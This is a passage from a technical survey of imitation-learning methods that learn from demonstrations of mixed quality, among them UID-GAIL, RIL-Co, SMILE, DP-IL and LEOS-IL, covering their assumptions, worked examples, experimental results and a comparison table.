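Wang and colleagues' own method, UID-GAIL, doesn't estimate weights. Its discriminator treats the demonstrations as a mixture in which a share $m$ looks like the agent's current behaviour, and tries to reward only the rest. In the notation used so far, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_w\;\min\Big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log(1-D_w)]-m\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\log(1-D_w)]\Big\}+m\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\log D_w].$$

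The subtraction removes the part of the data that resembles the agent. The inner minimum at zero has the same purpose as the correction from Kiryo and colleagues that 2IWIL uses. When no correction is needed, the best discriminator is $D=m\,p_\theta/p$.

Suppose the raw data contain A and B equally often, and the agent currently behaves like the weaker demonstrators, doing A 30% of the time. With $m=0.7$, UID-GAIL gives the agent a reward of 0.87 for A and 0.02 for B, while plain GAIL would give 0.98 and 0.54. Measured by the gap between the two rewards, UID-GAIL pushes the agent away from its current behavior about twice as hard.

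But once the agent does A half the time, both actions earn the same reward, so training stops pushing it toward A, even though the expert does A 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, training ends when the agent matches the whole mixture, as in plain GAIL. They argue that the advantage comes from the order of learning. An untrained agent resembles the poor demonstrations, so the remaining part of the data is mostly good, and the agent imitates that part first and the rest later.

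The discriminators behaved roughly as this account predicts. UID-GAIL's discriminator recognised non-optimal demonstrations better than GAIL's did, and its accuracy on optimal ones fell during training. However, the account depends on the untrained agent resembling the poor demonstrators. A random policy may resemble a beginner who moves erratically, but it does not resemble someone who consistently walks in the wrong direction.

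When a quarter of the data was optimal, UID-GAIL scored significantly higher than GAIL in four of six tests on three simulated robots. It also performed best of five methods on a nut-assembly task with ten human recordings, three of which counted as optimal. Wang and colleagues say the method needs no prior information because they treat $m$ as a setting to tune. A value of 0.7 usually worked best, but a user without access to the true return would have no obvious way to tune $m$.

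They also ran ranking and confidence methods on the same data. The ranking methods, T-REX and D-REX, did poorly in most cases. The confidence methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, did clearly better, and 2IWIL came close to UID-GAIL on Ant and Walker2d. The confidence scores were again substitutes, this time the normalised reward of the policy that produced each recording.

### RIL-Co: assuming that experts are the majority

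In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) explicitly assume that the expert supplies more than half the data. Their method, RIL-Co, trains a classifier $g$ to give high values to expert pairs and low values to non-expert ones, without labels for either.

The positive class is the whole set of demonstrations, so it contains mistakes. The negative class is half agent behaviour and half non-expert behaviour. The theory treats the agent as a mixture too, acting like the expert a fraction $\kappa$ of the time and like the non-experts otherwise. Training should raise $\kappa$ from about 0 to 1. Expert pairs make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the positive class and $\kappa/2$ of the negative class.

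RIL-Co deals with this overlap through a symmetric loss, which is one where $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is the same number for every $z$. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^z)$ is symmetric, because the sum is always 1. GAIL's logistic loss is not. If the same expert pair appears once in each class, its total loss is $\ell(g)+\ell(-g)$, a constant, so it has no effect on the classifier. Only the surplus in one class matters. The whole risk becomes

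$$R(g)=\Big(\alpha-\frac{\kappa}{2}\Big)R_{\text{clean}}(g)+\text{constant},$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the risk on perfectly sorted data. As long as the bracket is positive, the best classifier is the one that perfect labels would produce.

Since $\kappa$ can reach 1, the bracket stays positive throughout training only if $\alpha$ is above one half. With $\alpha=0.6$, the bracket falls from 0.6 at the start to 0.1 at the end, so the signal gets much weaker as the agent improves. If the expert supplied a third of the data, the bracket would reach zero when two thirds of the agent's behaviour was expert, and after that the classifier would favour the non-experts. A larger share of non-expert pairs in the negative class would allow a smaller share of expert data, but Tangkaratt and colleagues kept the non-expert share at one half because RIL-Co has to estimate which pairs are non-expert.

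RIL-Co uses the classifier itself to guess which state-action pairs are non-expert, which is risky because training a classifier on its own mistakes reinforces them. RIL-Co therefore splits the demonstrations in two and trains a classifier on each half. In every round, each classifier labels 640 pairs from its own half, and the 128 it rates least expert-like become negative examples for the other classifier.

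Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated robots with 10,000 expert pairs and up to 7,500 from weaker policies. RIL-Co beat the other methods when roughly 20% to 40% of the data was non-expert. With only expert data, GAIL tended to do better. RIL-Co's performance dropped when they replaced the symmetric loss with the logistic loss or used one classifier instead of two.

In all these tests, most of the data came from the expert. Yuan and colleagues later tried RIL-Co on HalfCheetah data without an expert majority, and it failed to learn the expert's policy. Wu and colleagues' data would not meet the majority requirement either, because only a third of it came from the expert.

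### Treating poor demonstrations as noisy ones

Yuan and colleagues' own method, SMILE, assumes that a poor demonstrator acts like a good one with noise added to the actions. If that is true, the amount of noise measures the difference in skill, and no majority is necessary.

SMILE borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step. It adds $t$ steps of Gaussian noise to the demonstrated actions and trains a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise. To compare the agent with a demonstrator, it finds the number of steps that best explains the difference between them:

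$$t(\tau)=\arg\min_{t}\;\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\big\|a-\big(a_{\text{agent}}-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(s,a_{\text{agent}},t)\big)\big\|^2.$$

Here $a_{\text{agent}}$ is the action the agent would take in the recorded state, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise after $t$ steps. If removing three steps of noise from the agent's actions brings them closest to the demonstrator's, SMILE treats the agent as three steps worse than the demonstrator. If removing no noise gives the closest match, SMILE treats the agent as at least as good as the demonstrator and discards the recording. The agent then keeps learning from the remaining recordings.

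Yuan and colleagues checked these estimates against true returns on HalfCheetah. Each row shows a different stage of training, and dashes mark groups that SMILE had already discarded.

| Agent's return | Recordings at 0–1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 6,000–7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,458 | 0.26 steps | 2.16 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4,354 | – | 0.66 | 2.69 | 2.52 |
| 6,183 | – | – | 1.54 | 1.63 |

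The measure separates very poor recordings from good ones but barely distinguishes good from excellent. In the last row, the agent earns 6,183, yet SMILE still rates recordings worth 4,000 to 5,000 as better than the agent. These errors are fairly harmless, since SMILE keeps some mediocre data instead of throwing away good data. SMILE reached the expert's level on most tasks, and its performance fell a lot without the filter.

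The test data suited the method, because Yuan and colleagues made the poor demonstrations by adding Gaussian noise to an expert's actions. The source of the poor data mattered a lot in Tangkaratt and colleagues' tests of VILD, an earlier method that also assumes Gaussian noise. VILD did about as well as RIL-Co when the poor data were expert actions with Gaussian noise, but it did badly with data from half-trained policies, even with 10% of such data. Half-trained policies, like people with bad habits, can make consistent errors rather than random ones.

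SMILE also works only with continuous actions. With a small set of discrete actions, noise can easily replace a bad action with a better one.

#### Repairing demonstrations

*Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, a later paper by Wang and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to repair poor demonstrations instead of discarding them. Their method, DP-IL, trains the model on a few demonstrations that the user knows are optimal. It then adds enough noise to each poor state-action pair to mask the original fault, and uses the model to remove all the noise. The repaired pairs can be used for behavioural cloning or GAIL.

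Adding too little noise leaves the fault in place, while adding too much erases the original state-action pair, so the model produces something close to a random sample of the optimal data. DP-IL changes the state as well as the action, and the repaired pair is not guaranteed to be physically possible.

Wang and colleagues compared the cloning version of DP-IL with four other ways of using both kinds of data on four simulated robots. Each robot had six sets of poor demonstrations, half from noisy experts and half from partly trained policies. DP-IL had the highest average return in 20 of the 24 cases, using whichever amount of added noise worked best in each case. Repair can also lower the return. On the least noisy Hopper data, cloning all the data unrepaired gave a return of 3,090, while cloning the repaired data gave 1,825.

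On the noisiest data, the GAIL version of DP-IL also beat WGAIL, as well as 2IWIL and IC-GAIL when they used the substitute scores described earlier. The poor demonstrations in that test were optimal ones with noise added, which is the kind of flaw DP-IL is designed to repair.

A smaller test used ten human recordings of a robot arm moving a nut towards a peg, with the best two as the known-optimal data. DP-IL succeeded in 86% of 50 attempts, DWBC (an offline method that also needs some optimal data) in 82%, plain cloning in 76% and BCND in 56%. DP-IL beat DWBC by only two attempts. BCND's result fits the earlier argument about drift, since the optimal recordings were a small minority.

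### Using the demonstrators' identities

LEOS-IL, Pan and colleagues' 2026 method for sorting data by demonstrator, assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two behaviours, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. If so, an action that skilled demonstrators take more often than less skilled ones is probably good.

Suppose two people record equal amounts of data. The first acts optimally 80% of the time and the second 20%. With the A/B figures from before, the first does A 78% of the time and the second 42%. A classifier that predicts who produced a pair will assign the first person a probability of 0.65 for an A and 0.275 for a B. If the two skill levels are known, a formula converts these probabilities into the correct confidence scores for this data, without anyone having to supply the scores. The probability that the pair is optimal is 0.75 for A and 0.125 for B.

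The skill levels are unknown, so LEOS-IL starts with random ones and alternates between training the scoring model with the current levels and setting each person's level to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5. This rounding can distort the result. In the example, every A counts as optimal and every B as non-optimal, so the levels become 0.78 and 0.42 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The formula then gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, so the expert's occasional B is discarded. The error should be small when good and poor demonstrators rarely produce the same pairs.

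The alternation could also settle on the mirror image, with the two people's skills reversed, which is why LEOS-IL still needs an expert check.

In the second stage, the agent trains in the environment with $-\log(1-f)$ as its reward, where $f$ is the predicted score, and its own attempts help correct the scoring model. Pan and colleagues point out that even with perfect scores, the agent may not learn the expert's policy, because it may concentrate on a few pairs with very high scores. Their proof that the agent recovers the expert's behaviour needs an extra condition.

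In the reported experiments, LEOS-IL beat the other methods both when skill levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and when they all lay between 0.05 and 0.15. In both settings, it came close to methods trained on only the optimal data. The second result is more impressive because neither RIL-Co's majority assumption nor BCND's would hold in that setting.

Real demonstrators are unlikely to all behave poorly in the same way. One may take short steps while another leans to the left, and a classifier can use either habit to tell them apart. LEOS-IL could then treat a skilled person's harmless habit as part of their skill. ILEED, an earlier method that also estimates each demonstrator's skill, makes the stronger assumption that poor behaviour means choosing actions uniformly at random.

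The table lists what each method needs in place of confidence scores.

| Method | Replaces scores with | Main assumption | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | A ranking of a few recordings | Learning from good pairs also corrects the ranking | Needs useful behaviour in the data and the same dynamics for demonstrator and agent |
| BCND | The clone's own action probabilities | Most of the data is optimal | Worse than plain cloning on Ant with under 25% optimal data |
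| WGAIL | The discriminator and the agent's policy | Training goes well enough to make both informative | About equal to GAIL on Ant with under 25% optimal data |
| UID-GAIL | Similarity to the current agent | An untrained agent resembles the poor demonstrators | In theory, ends by copying the whole mixture |
| RIL-Co | Labels from two classifiers | Over half the data comes from the expert | Failed on HalfCheetah data without an expert majority |
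| SMILE | Estimated noise between agent and demonstrator | Poor demonstrators are noisy versions of good ones | Works only with continuous actions |
| DP-IL | A few demonstrations known to be optimal | Poor pairs are noisy versions of optimal ones | Worse than plain cloning on mildly noisy Hopper data |
| LEOS-IL | Demonstrators' identities and at least one expert check | Everyone mixes the same two behaviours | Cannot learn from demonstrators of equal skill |
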